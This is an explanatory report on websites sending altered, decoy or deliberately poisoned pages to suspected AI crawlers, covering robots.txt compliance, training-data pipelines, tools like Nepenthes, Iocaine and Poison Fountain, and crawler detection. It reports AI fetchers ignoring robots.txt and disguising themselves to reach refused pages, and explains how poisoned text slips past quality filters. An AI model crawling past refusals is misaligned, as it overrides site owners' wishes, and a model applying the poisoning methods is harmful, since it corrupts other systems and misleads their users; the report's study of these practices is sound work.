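# Serving altered or poisoned pages to suspected AI crawlers: how it works, whether it works, and whether it is right

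## How websites, crawlers and training data are connected

Some website owners try to recognise the automated programs that collect text for AI systems and send them a different page from the one human readers see. The altered page may contain true but irrelevant text, endless gibberish, or a plausible article with deliberate errors. Some owners do this to reduce the load on their servers. Others want to damage AI models whose makers never asked permission to use the owners' writing.

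LWN, a small news site about Linux and free software, shows how a site owner comes to consider serving altered pages to crawlers. Its editor, Corbet (2025), wrote in *Fighting the AI scraperbot scourge* that bots kept trying to download the whole site, which held over 750,000 articles, comments and other items, plus many hundreds of thousands of archived emails. Asking them to stay away did little good, because most never read the file where a site puts such requests. LWN had for years limited how fast any one address could fetch pages, but this traffic came from millions of addresses, each making no more than two or three requests a week. Surges in this traffic noticeably slowed the site for readers.

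People suggested that Corbet lead the bots into a maze of garbage pages, but Corbet declined. The maze might trap search engines that follow the rules, garbage did not seem to deter the bots, and LWN's server would have to serve the pages. Like most site owners, Corbet also had to guess who was behind the traffic. The bots did not identify themselves, and Corbet inferred from the volume and timing of the traffic that it was for AI training.

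### What a crawler does

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically. It starts with a list of addresses, requests the first page, saves whatever the server sends back, and adds any new links it finds there to the list. Then it takes the next address and does the same.

Each request to a website identifies its sender by an IP address, the number to which the server sends its reply, and a user-agent header, a line of text naming the program. A crawler's operator cannot easily fake an IP address, since the reply has to arrive somewhere, but can rent many addresses and put any name in the header. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, tested 18 chatbots and found that many fetched pages while posing as ordinary browsers.

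Crawlers that do give a name usually have one of four jobs:

| Job | What happens to the page | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The operator adds its text to the material for training a model | GPTBot (OpenAI), ClaudeBot (Anthropic), Bytespider (ByteDance) |
| Search | The operator indexes it, so that a search engine or chatbot can find it later | Googlebot, OAI-SearchBot, PerplexityBot |
| Archive | The operator stores a copy that other people can download | CCBot (Common Crawl) |
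| Live retrieval | An AI system reads it at once to answer somebody's question | ChatGPT-User, Claude-User, Perplexity-User |

The effect of an altered page depends on which kind of crawler fetches it. If a live-retrieval crawler does, the page's content can appear in an answer within seconds, without any training. Pages fetched by a training crawler go through a long filtering process first, and any effect on a model comes months later.

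One crawler can also do several jobs. Cloudflare, a company that relays and filters traffic for more than 20% of the web, classes Googlebot as mixed-use because Google uses it to gather pages for both its search engine and its AI products. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Cloudflare's July 2026 review (by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear), reports that mixed-use crawlers make up over 36% of crawler activity. Blocking such a crawler blocks it for both purposes, which is a problem for a site owner who wants to be in search results but not in training data.

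### robots.txt and who obeys it

The usual way to refuse a crawler is robots.txt, a text file at a site's root address. It dates from 1994, and the internet's standards body formalized it in 2022 as RFC 9309. The file consists of groups of rules. A crawler is supposed to fetch the file first, find the group that names it, and follow that group's rules. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Googlebot may read everything, GPTBot and ChatGPT-User may read nothing, and every other crawler must keep out of one directory.

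A robots.txt file can't stop a crawler that ignores it. RFC 9309 states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". The server will still send a disallowed page to anyone who requests it.

The share of sites that refuse AI crawlers this way depends heavily on which sites are counted. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) examined the files of 569 startup websites on 7 October 2026. Eighteen (3.2%) blocked at least one training crawler, three blocked an AI search crawler, and 467 did not mention any AI crawler. Startups want to be found, so they have less reason than most to refuse. *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), a survey by Zyte, which sells web scraping, found that 12.7% of top landing pages refuse AI crawlers by name. In the sample behind *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a tracker from the news industry standards body IPTC, 41.3% of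 sites refuse CCBot and 38.5% refuse Bytespider.

The lack of a refusal in a site's robots.txt is weak evidence that its owner consents. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Many of those who hadn't wanted to use it once they knew what it was.

In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu and colleagues set up test sites to see which crawlers obeyed robots.txt. Most training crawlers from large companies did, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot, CCBot and Meta's crawler. Bytespider read the file but crawled the sites anyway. Smaller operators did much worse, with 20 of 23 third-party assistant crawlers never fetching the file.

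Compliance with robots.txt has slipped most in live retrieval. ChatGPT's fetcher respected the file when Liu and colleagues prompted it to visit their sites. In December 2025, OpenAI removed the promise to comply from that fetcher's documentation, on the ground that a person had asked for the page (PPC Land, 2026). This argument has some merit, because it isn't obvious that a program is a "crawler" in the 1994 sense when it opens a page for someone who may open it in a browser. Perplexity and Google take a similar position, while Anthropic says that all its bots follow robots.txt.

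The companies' fetchers behave as the companies say they do. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, ran test sites between September and November 2026 and logged every request. Anthropic's fetcher had read robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. OpenAI's fetcher never requested the file. The researchers could trace no robots.txt requests to xAI, whose fetcher also posed as a Mac browser and came from more than a thousand networks. The test sites allowed everything, so the experiment couldn't show whether any fetcher would break the rules, but a fetcher that doesn't read the rules can hardly be following them.

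TollBit has also collected field data on actual breaches, though it sells bot monitoring and content licensing and so has an interest in the results. PPC Land reports that in the first half of 2026, about 15% of the page fetchers TollBit identified on European sites reached pages those sites had disallowed. ChatGPT-User did so on nearly half of the European sites that had named it.

These figures probably overstate how well crawlers comply overall, because researchers can only measure the ones they can identify. None of the figures would include the bots that swamped LWN. Occasionally someone catches a disguised crawler. For example, *terms.txt* (2026) cites Cloudflare's August 2025 finding that Perplexity was using undeclared names and rotating networks to fetch pages from sites that had disallowed its declared crawler. Even full compliance may not keep a site out of chatbots' answers. Seiden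 and colleagues found that a new robots.txt rule did little to prevent this once a search engine had indexed the site.

Many big sites have therefore stopped relying on the request in robots.txt and refuse to serve the page instead. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) visited the 10,000 most popular sites with two programs that differed only in the name they gave. About 21% of sites refused the program identified as ChatGPT-User but served the one identified as Chrome. Most of those sites had no such refusal in their robots.txt files.

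### How much crawling there is

Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (March 2025) reported that AI crawlers made more than 50 billion requests a day on its network, just under 1% of all the requests it saw. Over the whole of 2025, according to BetaNews' *Cloudflare report shows how AI bots, encryption, and growing attacks*, Googlebot made about 4.5% of requests for HTML pages and all other AI bots together made about 4.2%. These shares can't be compared directly with the March figure, because HTML pages are only a part of what browsers request (images and scripts make up much of the rest). Search Engine Land's *Cloudflare* article reports that Cloudflare blocked 416 billion AI bot requests between 1 July and early December 2025, or under 3 billion a day.

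It is clearer that AI traffic is rising than how much of it there is. TollBit's data, reported in TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*, show one AI visit for every 200 human visits at the start of 2025 and one for every 31 by the end. TollBit and Cloudflare differ on what is driving the growth. TollBit saw training crawls fall by around 15% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while live retrieval grew by a third. Weiss and colleagues report that training's share of crawler requests on Cloudflare rose from 22% in spring 2025 to 52% in June 2026. The two sets of figures cover different periods and customers, so both could be right.

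Crawlers' share of requests also understates the load they put on a site. Human readers mostly visit a few popular pages, and servers keep ready-made copies of those, but crawlers try to fetch everything. Chen, Canini and colleagues note that Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, has found that AI crawlers favour rarely read pages. Wikimedia's main data centres have to handle each of those requests because the stored copies can't serve them. LWN has the same problem, with far fewer machines and an archive going back more than twenty years.

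### From a web page to a training corpus

If GPTBot takes a page from a cooking site, the page goes to OpenAI, and outsiders can't follow it any further. They can follow a page taken by CCBot, because its operator, Common Crawl, is a non-profit that publishes its crawls for anyone to download. Many AI developers have trained on Common Crawl's archive. Researchers also use it as a stand-in for private crawls. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), for example, treats its files as a reasonable proxy for the pages that a standard crawler can reach.

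The archive holds whatever the server sent. If the cooking site sent CCBot an altered page, then that is the page on file.

Raw archive pages are mostly useless for training, so developers put them through a curation pipeline, a fixed sequence of filters that produces the training corpus, the body of text on which they train a model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, describe the typical order:

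1. Extraction. Software strips out menus, advertisements and code, and keeps the main text. The recipe survives and the cookie banner doesn't.
2. Language identification. A classifier guesses the language, and the developer keeps the ones wanted.
3. Quality rules. Simple tests throw out text that looks broken. C4, an early and influential corpus, kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark, which would cost our recipe most of its ingredient list.
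4. Duplicate removal. If forty sites have copied the same recipe nearly word for word, most of the copies go.

Some newer pipelines also use a trained model to score each page. For example, the pipeline for FineWeb-Edu, a dataset derived from the public corpus FineWeb, scores pages for educational value. Pipelines for program code check a file's licence and structure instead of its prose.

None of these steps checks whether the recipe works. Zhang and colleagues point out that the design assumes a document's surface quality reflects its content. That assumption is sensible for ordinary web pages, where badly written ones tend to be worthless, but much less reliable when someone has deliberately written a fluent page of false information.

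Data poisoning means adding material to a model's training data to change how the model behaves, either by making it worse in general or by planting a particular fault. A false page that an AI system retrieves while answering a question can make the answer wrong, but this is not data poisoning in this sense because it does not change the model.

### Earlier traps for bots

People were feeding junk to bots before AI crawlers existed. In the 1990s the targets were email harvesters, programs that searched web pages for addresses to sell to spammers. A commenter on OSnews, a technology news site, remembers a script from the middle or late 1990s called "webpoison", which generated endless random links to pages of bogus content. The harvester followed the links and filled its list with junk. This is one person's recollection, but the design is nearly identical to the mazes that people now build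 for AI crawlers.

Chen, Chen and Karray trace research on "cloaking" back about two decades. A site that uses cloaking shows a search engine's crawler one page and its human visitors another. Web spammers used it then to seek a higher ranking than their real pages deserved.

Project Honey Pot, which Cloudflare's future founders started in 2004, used bait to identify harvesters. Website owners could install free email traps on their pages and share the data these collected in exchange for lists of the IP addresses that crawlers were using. One owner's trap could therefore protect another owner's site. The traps worked less well as bots improved. Cloudflare says bots now watch for hidden links and similar giveaways, and gives this as its reason for wanting to build networks of realistic pages instead.

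## The kinds of altered page and the tools that make them

The tools that site owners now use on AI crawlers produce very different pages. Cloudflare's tool serves accurate paragraphs about science, while a service called Poison Fountain serves computer code with deliberate bugs. The pages differ in whether their content is false and whether the owner mainly wants to waste the crawler's resources or damage a model.

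A decoy page contains true, or at least harmless, text unrelated to the site. The crawler's operator spends money downloading and processing it and gets none of the site's real content. A poisoned page contains deliberate errors meant to make a model trained on it worse. Security researchers make a similar distinction between attacks on availability, which use up a system's resources, and attacks on integrity, which corrupt what the system produces. Zhang and colleagues class crawler mazes as availability attacks and poisoning services as integrity attacks.

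A crawler maze is an endless set of generated pages that link to one another. The term describes the links, whatever the pages contain. Most mazes contain gibberish, which isn't exactly false because it rarely makes a claim. But an owner can fill a maze with anything, including decoy pages or poisoned pages.

A flawed copy is a real article from the site with some of its words or facts changed. If the owner made it to damage a model, it is also a poisoned page. Finally, on some pages, a person looking at the screen sees one set of words and a program reading the page's code finds another.

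| Kind | Is the content false? | Main aim | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy page | No | Waste the crawler's effort | AI Labyrinth |
| Crawler maze | Usually meaningless | Waste the crawler's effort | Nepenthes, Iocaine |
| Flawed copy | Yes, or garbled | Damage a model | Heydon Pickering's scrambled articles |
| Poisoned page | Yes, but plausible | Damage a model | Poison Fountain, Miasma |
| Text with two readings | Only in the version that programs read | Keep the real text from crawlers | ShieldFont |

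Owners' aims are less clear-cut than the table suggests. 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots* quotes the developer of Nepenthes recommending it for use either "defensively", to bury a site's real pages under fake ones, or "offensively", to fill AI companies' disks with rubbish. Nobody can tell from the page alone which aim its owner had.

### Why not just block the crawler?

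A simpler alternative to all of these tools is to send a recognised crawler a short error message instead of a page. This uses very few resources and deceives nobody. A commenter on Hackaday, a technology site for hobbyists, objected to Nepenthes by asking why anyone who can detect a crawler wouldn't just disconnect it.

The usual reason for serving altered pages instead of blocking a crawler is that its operator can tell from a block that the site has spotted it. Cloudflare says it built AI Labyrinth for this reason, because operators who notice a block change their methods and the site has to detect them again. In an interview with the podcast Open Source Security, Gergely Nagy, the developer of Iocaine, described seeing this happen. Nagy at first answered bots with random error codes, and some of them came back in greater numbers and better disguised. They behaved somewhat better when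 Nagy sent them garbage with a "success" code. Bots that openly identified themselves as ChatGPT's or Claude's didn't usually react to errors this way.

This evidence is fairly thin, since it comes from one operator's logs and a company that sells bot protection. Even if the claim is right, it only supports serving crawlers something that looks like a page, because an accurate page would keep a crawler from learning it had been detected as well as a false one would.

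### Nepenthes

A pseudonymous programmer, Aaron B., released Nepenthes, the simplest of the mazes, in January 2025 and named it after a genus of carnivorous pitcher plants. The site's owner adds a link to it, and a crawler that follows the link gets a page with about a dozen more links, according to heise online's *Nepenthes*. These all lead back to Nepenthes, which never runs out of pages because it generates a new one for each address the crawler requests and doesn't need to store any.

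Each address in the maze has its own text, which stays the same on every visit, so the maze looks like a large collection of ordinary files. If the text changed each time, the crawler's operator could easily recognise the trap.

Nepenthes also sends its pages very slowly to keep the crawler's connection open. *Nepenthes tarpit*, a user's blog post from 2025, compares this to Slowloris in reverse. Slowloris is an attack in which a program sends requests so slowly that a web server uses up its free connections waiting for them. With Nepenthes, the server ties up the crawler's connections.

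It isn't clear how many crawlers get stuck. A commenter cited by heise online said that modern crawlers fetch only a limited number of pages from any one site, in which case the maze would waste only that many requests. Aaron B. replied that several million lines of access logs showed otherwise, even for Google's crawler. Those logs show heavy crawler traffic, but they don't show that any crawler got stuck, because a large crawler with a generous page limit would also make many requests.

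### How a Markov chain writes gibberish

The text on a Nepenthes page is optional. Owners who want some can have a Markov chain generate it. In its simplest form, a Markov chain picks each word by looking only at the word before. Suppose that the source text has three sentences:

- The cook tasted the soup.
- The cat tasted the fish.
- The fish was in the soup.

The program starts by counting which words follow which. "The" appears six times: twice before "soup", twice before "fish", once before "cook" and once before "cat". The program divides these counts by six to get probabilities, then repeats the process for every other word, using that word's own total.

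| Current word | What comes next |
|---|---|
| (start of sentence) | the: 1 |
| the | soup: 1/3; fish: 1/3; cook: 1/6; cat: 1/6 |
| cook | tasted: 1 |
| cat | tasted: 1 |
| tasted | the: 1 |
| fish | was: 1/2; end of sentence: 1/2 |
| was | in: 1 |
| in | the: 1 |
| soup | end of sentence: 1 |

To write a sentence, the program begins with "the" and draws the next word at random, using these probabilities. Say it draws "cook". The next two words have to be "tasted the". Then it draws "fish", then "was", which forces "in the", and finally "soup", which ends the sentence:

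*The cook tasted the fish was in the soup.*

The chance of getting this sentence is 1/6 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/3, or 1 in 108. Every pair of neighbouring words in it comes from the source, but the sentence doesn't make sense as a whole because, when the program reached "fish", it had no record that there was already a verb. The program can also produce "The cat tasted the soup", which makes sense and appears nowhere in the source. The chance of getting that sentence is 1 in 18.

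Owners feed their generators much longer texts. The setup in *Nepenthes tarpit* uses Homer's *Iliad*. Nagy's demonstration site for Iocaine mixes *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, *Brave New World*, Swift's *A Modest Proposal*, the script of *Bee Movie* and a short Hungarian poem. Nagy says the output is most believable when the sources share a language and a style. Nepenthes comes without any source text because, according to its project page as quoted by a Hackaday commenter, the mazes look different and are harder to detect if every owner picks a different one.

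The resulting text is fluent for only a few words at a time. For example, Zhang and colleagues quote a Nepenthes page on which the Red Sox, against the Dutch, were "largely outside of the population of Las Vegas".

### Iocaine

Nagy built Iocaine after a simpler method stopped working. Nagy had configured the server to recognise certain bots by name and send them the whole script of *Bee Movie*, but more of the bots stopped identifying themselves.

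A crawler enters Nepenthes by following a link, but Iocaine can catch it at any address on the site. Iocaine works with the site's reverse proxy, which receives every outside request and passes it to the software that holds the pages. The proxy first sends each request to Iocaine, which runs a script of rules on it and keeps no record of the visitor's earlier requests. If the rules class the visitor as a crawler, Iocaine generates a page of garbage and the proxy sends that. Otherwise, Iocaine returns a special status code, and the proxy fetches the real page from the software that holds it.

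*iocaine 1.0.0* documents an early version of the program that only made garbage pages and left the proxy to sort visitors. By *iocaine 3.5.1*, the program had the scripting engine that now sorts visitors, and it could also give them a small computational puzzle as a last resort. It doesn't deliberately slow crawlers down, but it marks the links on its garbage pages so that it can recognise any visitor who later follows one.

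The difference from Nepenthes matters most when Iocaine's rules misclassify a human reader as a crawler. That reader gets gibberish in place of the article they asked for, while someone who strays into Nepenthes has clicked an odd link and can go back.

Zhang and colleagues tested how a maze affects a crawler with no built-in page limit. They ran Iocaine on their own machine, alongside an ordinary site with similar page sizes and the same number of links per page. The crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. In Iocaine, it found an average of 4.37 new addresses per request, so its queue kept growing. When the researchers stopped it at 1,500 requests, it still had 5,053 addresses left to visit.

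The pages in that test had titles, metadata and links but no article text, unlike the ones on Nagy's demonstration site. The difference is probably because the script controls the content as well as the sorting, so two copies of Iocaine can produce quite different pages.

### AI Labyrinth

Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth, announced in March 2025, is a maze of decoy pages generated in advance by an open-source language model. The model first listed varied topics and then wrote a page on each, which gave more convincing results than asking for pages directly. Software removes anything that could run as malicious code, and Cloudflare stores the pages.

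When a customer has turned the feature on and Cloudflare detects what looks like unauthorised crawling, it inserts hidden links to the stored pages into the customer's real pages. Other visitors don't receive the links, and each stored page carries an instruction for search engines to leave it out of their results. The suspected crawler still gets the real page it requested, so the maze helps the owner only if the crawler follows the links.

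Unlike most makers of mazes, Cloudflare has a policy on truthfulness. It says it doesn't want to add to misinformation on the internet, so the content is "real and related to scientific facts", though irrelevant to the site. On the first of the two questions, then, AI Labyrinth pages are true by design. They may still contain errors, because language models make things up and the announcement mentions a check for malicious code but none for facts. But an accidental error, unlike a planted one, wouldn't turn a decoy page into a poisoned page.

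Cloudflare acknowledges that decoy pages unrelated to a site's subject don't fit the structure of every site they appear on. This may make no difference to a crawler that collects everything, but it might to a program that uses a language model to choose its next step. *WebMaze* (2026) deals with automated scanners of this second kind, which probe a website for ways to attack it. They may abandon a decoy that looks too different from the real application or doesn't respond when they interact with it. WebMaze therefore builds its decoys from captured pages of the real site, uses a language model to fill them with text in the site's terminology, and makes them answer requests as working pages would.

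### Scrambled copies of real articles

The web developer Heydon Pickering publishes some articles in two versions, a readable one for people and search engines and a scrambled one for AI crawlers. *Poisoning Well* explains the method and is itself published this way. Software labels the parts of speech in the original, then replaces nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with random ones from a fixed list. "This is rather technical and highly intensive" becomes "This is reluctantly nasty and cheerfully blue-eyed". Sometimes the labelling goes wrong and the software replaces only part of a word, turning "crawlers" into "clazylers", which Pickering decided might be an advantage.

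The method doesn't try to detect crawlers. A link at the top of the readable article leads to a scrambled copy, with a note telling people what it is. The link is labeled "nofollow", a request that crawlers not follow it. Pickering assumes Google's crawler will respect the label and AI crawlers won't. The scrambled copy links to other scrambled copies, so a crawler that ignores the label enters a small maze of them.

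Pickering wants to contaminate what models produce, so these pages are an attempt at poison, though a crude one. Very few of the sentences state falsehoods that a model could learn as facts. The crawler can also still read the original, because the altered copy is an extra page. Pickering isn't sure this works and mainly hopes that many writers will do something similar.

### Poison Fountain and Miasma

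Poison Fountain makes its errors much harder to see. Futurism reported in January 2026 that the project was offering website owners links to an endless supply of "poisoned" training data, with the declared purpose of damaging AI systems. The owner's site passes a crawler's request to Poison Fountain's server, which returns a new page each time.

About half of what Zhang and colleagues collected was computer code and half was prose. Of 50 prose samples they classified, 41 resembled technical documentation and 7 resembled news. Roughly two-thirds of the pages the researchers checked by hand had at least one error. One piece of code checks whether a value exists, but its two actions are reversed, so it writes "nothing" when there is a value and tries to write the value when there is none. All its commands are real, and a computer would accept the code. A sports report gives an ordinary account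 of a baseball game delayed by bad weather, except that one of the teams, the Fort Worth Astros, doesn't exist.

Each error that the researchers confirmed appeared only once in 2,000 pages. The phrases that did recur were harmless material such as licence texts and real names. An AI developer therefore can't find Poison Fountain's false claims by searching for a list of known ones.

The central feed gives one developer a lot of control over other people's websites. Between February and June 2026 the developer announced 11 new versions, each of which took effect on every participating site at once. The sites' owners didn't have to do anything, and presumably most of them never read what their sites were serving.

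Miasma, released in March 2026, puts the same feed inside a maze. According to its documentation, *miasma 0.2.3*, it fetches a page from Poison Fountain, adds several links back to itself, and sends the result to the crawler. The maze can be finite; in one documented example, Miasma stops adding links once a crawler has gone through about 100,000 pages. Miasma has no connection with Poison Fountain's makers, and its documentation warns that it can't guarantee that the feed's contents are safe.

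### Pages written by a language model

An owner who wants fluent text without depending on somebody else's feed can generate it with a language model. *Webmaster! It's time to serve slop to AI crawlers* (2026), a blog post, describes a first attempt, in which a web server sends text from a very small model, with 10 million parameters, to visitors who identify themselves as crawlers. Each page usually took about a second to generate. The pages weren't much better than Markov text, with lines such as "then it makes the gold and the the most perfect".

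The post ends with a more serious proposal, which its author hadn't yet carried out, to give a somewhat larger model the blog's real articles and have it introduce many subtle mistakes. The result would be a flawed copy in the same sense as Pickering's, but with the grammar and most of the facts intact.

Such a page would be harder to spot than Markov text, which has faulty sentences that software can catch without any facts about the subject. One common test is perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the next word. Text that wanders from baseball to the population of Las Vegas should be hard to predict, but a fluent page with one wrong date isn't, because nearly every word is what a careful writer would have used. Zhang and colleagues measured a median perplexity of 31 for Poison Fountain's prose and 42 for the real web pages in FineWeb, so by this test the poisoned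 text looked more normal than the real text.

Developers could try to detect machine-written text directly, but *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025) notes that detectors work well mainly on clean prose and are often unreliable on real web pages. False positives are also a bigger problem when machine-written pages are rare. Suppose that 100 pages out of 10,000 are machine-written, and that a detector finds all of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 99 human-written pages, about half of its total. Machine-written pages also aren't necessarily wrong. AI Labyrinth's, for example, are supposed to be accurate.

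The remaining option is to check the content. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the same instructions as their human checkers and asked them to find the errors in Poison Fountain's pages. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the human checkers scored 0.92 with one another, and the best model scored 0.57 with the humans. The models did better on invented facts than on broken logic, which a checker can only find by following the whole argument. The strongest models of late 2026, none of which were tested, would probably do better, but running one over billions of pages would be expensive.

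### ShieldFont and text with two readings

Sites that use ShieldFont, a free web font, serve every visitor the same page, so they don't need to detect crawlers. The Brazilian studio Seneda & Abrucio made the font with Playtype, a Danish type foundry. Fstoppers' *A New Font Reads Normally to You but Feeds AI Scrapers Nonsense* dates the project to October 2025, though it became widely known in July 2026.

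Fonts can contain rules for replacing one shape with another. Typographers use them for ligatures, as when "f" and "i" merge into a single character. ShieldFont applies the same kind of rule to whole words. A recipe page's code might contain "add a spoonful of sand", and the font would display "sand" as "salt". A person would see the real recipe, while a crawler that reads the code would collect the altered one.

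TechSpot's *This free font can trick AI scrapers into swallowing gibberish* (2026) explains that the studio chose replacement words by sorting its dictionary into about 250 groups by grammar and meaning, so that a plural noun replaces a plural noun and a past-tense verb replaces a past-tense verb. The tool swaps about a quarter of the words in a passage and so far handles only English.

The studio ran its text through FineWeb-Edu's quality filter. Only about one in ten of the passages that the filter had accepted before the swap still passed. Filtering out most of the shielded text helps writers who want to stay out of training data, but it hinders anyone trying to poison a model. The studio also found that 55.8% of shielded passages no longer made their original factual claim, so a crawler could still get the claim from the other 44.2%.

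A crawler can defeat the font by taking a picture of the page and running text recognition on it, though Posch (2026) points out in *ShieldFont* that this costs much more than reading the code. Posch also notes that search engines pick up the false words. So do the screen readers that blind people use, although ShieldFont has an experimental feature that gives them the real text. The font changes what software can read, so it doesn't distinguish training crawlers from other programs.

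Researchers have tried less drastic ways to do this. *ExpShield* (2024) adds material that people can't see, such as invisible characters between letters or text that the page's styling hides. *Out of Sight* (2026) deals with AI agents that browse the web, which often condense a long page before the model works with it. Its method, CAPE, makes invisible changes to the text so that the condensed version loses much of its meaning. In tests on three types of content, CAPE increased information loss by up to 75.8% over the best earlier method. It would affect live retrieval, and it aims to keep the content from the agent without teaching a model anything false.

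### Glaze and Nightshade

Artists had such tools for images before writers had them for text. Glaze, from 2023, slightly changes a picture's pixels so that its style registers as a different one to an image model. A person sees almost the same picture, but a model trained on it learns less about the artist's real style. Nightshade, from 2024, uses similar changes to attack the model. For example, it can make pictures of dogs register as cats, so that a model trained on enough of them draws cats when someone asks for a dog. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 100 such images can corrupt the response to one prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, a popular image generator.

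Like ShieldFont, these tools give everyone the same file. Their protection, unlike that of any altered web page, stays in the picture when somebody copies it to another site. This is much harder to do with prose, because readers notice a changed word far more easily than a slightly changed pixel. But later research that Zhang and colleagues cite found that the protection weakens when model trainers adapt to it or simply enlarge the image.

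### Hard cases for the definitions

Suppose a cooking site sends suspected crawlers an accurate article about volcanoes. The site has deceived the crawler's operator about what it publishes, and the operator may have paid to process a page it didn't want. But the article is still a decoy page rather than a poisoned one, because a model trained on it would learn only true things about volcanoes. This would be so even if the site's owner hoped to harm the model, since a poisoned page must have both deliberate errors and a harmful aim.

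Paywalls are harder to classify. A newspaper that shows non-subscribers only the first two paragraphs of an article isn't serving an altered page, because a crawler gets what any other non-subscriber gets. Some newspapers let Google's crawler read the full article so that people can find it by searching. That isn't an altered page either, since subscribers see the same text. But if a newspaper showed the full article to all human readers and the preview only to suspected crawlers, the preview would be an altered page. It would be closer to a partial block than to a decoy, because it would contain nothing false or irrelevant.

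An invented page can also be shown to everyone. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who spent 20 minutes on a web article ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. The writer made up the ranking and the championship it was based on, and took first place. Leading chatbots were repeating it within a day. The writer meant to fool AI systems, but people and crawlers saw the same thing, so it wasn't an altered page. Despite the post's title, it probably wasn't data poisoning either, because chatbots that repeat a page within a day have almost certainly found it by live retrieval.

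## Deciding which visitors are crawlers, and the cost of mistakes

Most tools that serve altered pages have to decide who is requesting a page before they respond. Iocaine, for example, has to decide from a single request, which contains no information about what the visitor will do with the page.

### Names

The easiest crawlers to recognise are those that send their names with their requests. Petrosyan (2026), in *Complete Crawler List For AI User-Agents*, lists these names and the address ranges their operators publish, and volunteers maintain a similar list called ai.robots.txt. Matching names against a list takes a server very little work and rarely flags a person as a crawler, because ordinary browsers don't send names like GPTBot.

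But many crawlers pose as browsers. Seiden and colleagues traced text collected by such crawlers to six of 18 chatbots. One of them, Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, seemed to rotate through a long list of browser names.

Attackers also pose as AI crawlers. Fastly's *AI Bot Cosplay* counts more than six million requests sent under AI crawlers' names to look for passwords and other private files. Markovic (2026) reports in *Threat actors are posing as AI crawlers to hunt for exposed credentials* that the impersonated companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A site can detect an impostor by checking whether its IP address is in the range the real company publishes. This only tests a name the visitor has given, so it doesn't help with a crawler that claims to be a browser.

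### Addresses

Limiting how many pages one address can fetch works against a crawler that runs on one machine. Some crawlers spread their requests over neighbouring addresses, and Corbet had some success against these at LWN by applying the limit to each block of 256 addresses. But much of LWN's traffic came from addresses scattered around the world, with no pattern that Corbet could see.

PatronView's *99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots* (2026) describes a similar flood. On 22 April 2026 the site, a database of American philanthropists, received 3.6 million requests from 361,844 addresses, or about ten from each. Nearly all were in China, so the owner blocked the whole country, and later Vietnam and Singapore. Blocking these countries did the site fairly little harm because 97% of its search traffic comes from the United States and Canada, but it would be a terrible choice for a site with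 readers in Asia.

Many of the addresses that crawlers use belong to people's homes. CrowdSec's *Inside a Residential Proxy Botnet* (2026) describes one scraping network that used 51,000 of them. Companies that rent out home connections get some of them through free VPN apps and apps that offer to remove adverts in exchange for spare bandwidth. People who install these apps often don't realise what they have agreed to. They keep using the same address, so a site that flags it will also flag the household.

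People can share an address with a crawler without installing anything. Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users*, explain that hundreds or even thousands of people may now share one address, partly because internet providers assign many customers the same one. Slides from the Multi-Service Networking Workshop (2025) report that these shared addresses are three times as likely as others to have their requests limited, despite similar scores for bot-like behaviour. Africa, Central Asia and South-East Asia have the highest proportion of shared addresses, so rules based on addresses probably mistake people there for crawlers more often.

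### Request behaviour

Corbet could see crawlers working through a sorted list of LWN's pages, but the same address never appeared twice in the sequence. Someone reading the log afterwards can recognise this pattern, but it's much harder to tell, as a request arrives, whether it comes from one of these crawlers or from a reader who wants that article.

Another clue is whether a visitor fetches the favicon, the small icon in a browser tab, as browsers do but many crawlers don't. In *Shy Guys*, Van Boxem, Barbette and colleagues (2026) tested this on a university's teaching site, changing the icon's URL daily so that browsers had to fetch it again. Over 11 days, the number of IP addresses that fetched the icon closely followed the number that submitted coursework, with a correlation of 0.87. The total number of IP addresses was much higher.

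The researchers combined this test with a check of the name in each request, looking for known bots, badly formed browser names and browser versions at least two years out of date. The combination found 67.7% of bot traffic, compared with less than 20% for existing methods, and wrongly flagged 3% of legitimate traffic. This is a good result for a method that needs only ordinary server logs, but it still misses about a third of bot traffic.

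It also catches people with unusual habits. When a commenter on Corbet's article recommended the favicon test, another replied that they had turned favicons off because their connection was slow. The first commenter, who had already advised slowing suspects down instead of blocking them, agreed that such clues should only adjust probabilities. Timing is also a problem, because a browser normally asks for the icon after it has received the page. On a first visit, the server therefore has to choose which page to send before it has this clue.

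### Browser checks

Chrome and Firefox send a header called Sec-Fetch-Mode, which crude crawlers posing as those browsers often leave out. Gergely Nagy, who develops Iocaine, made the missing header one of its main tests. A more demanding check makes the visitor run JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. In one week, PatronView's server sent out 1.28 million pages, but its visitor statistics, which only count browsers that run JavaScript, recorded 5,977 page views. The owner concluded that over 99% of the traffic was bots.

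Treating visitors that don't run JavaScript as bots is probably about right, but it misclassifies everyone who turns JavaScript off. Trent (2026), in *Let's Build Together*, introduces Drosera, a trap for AI agents, and admits that it makes this mistake. Castle's *How bot detection misfires on non mainstream browsers and privacy tools* reports that ad blockers, VPNs and privacy-focused browsers can also set off bot detectors. Castle sells bot detection, so it has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

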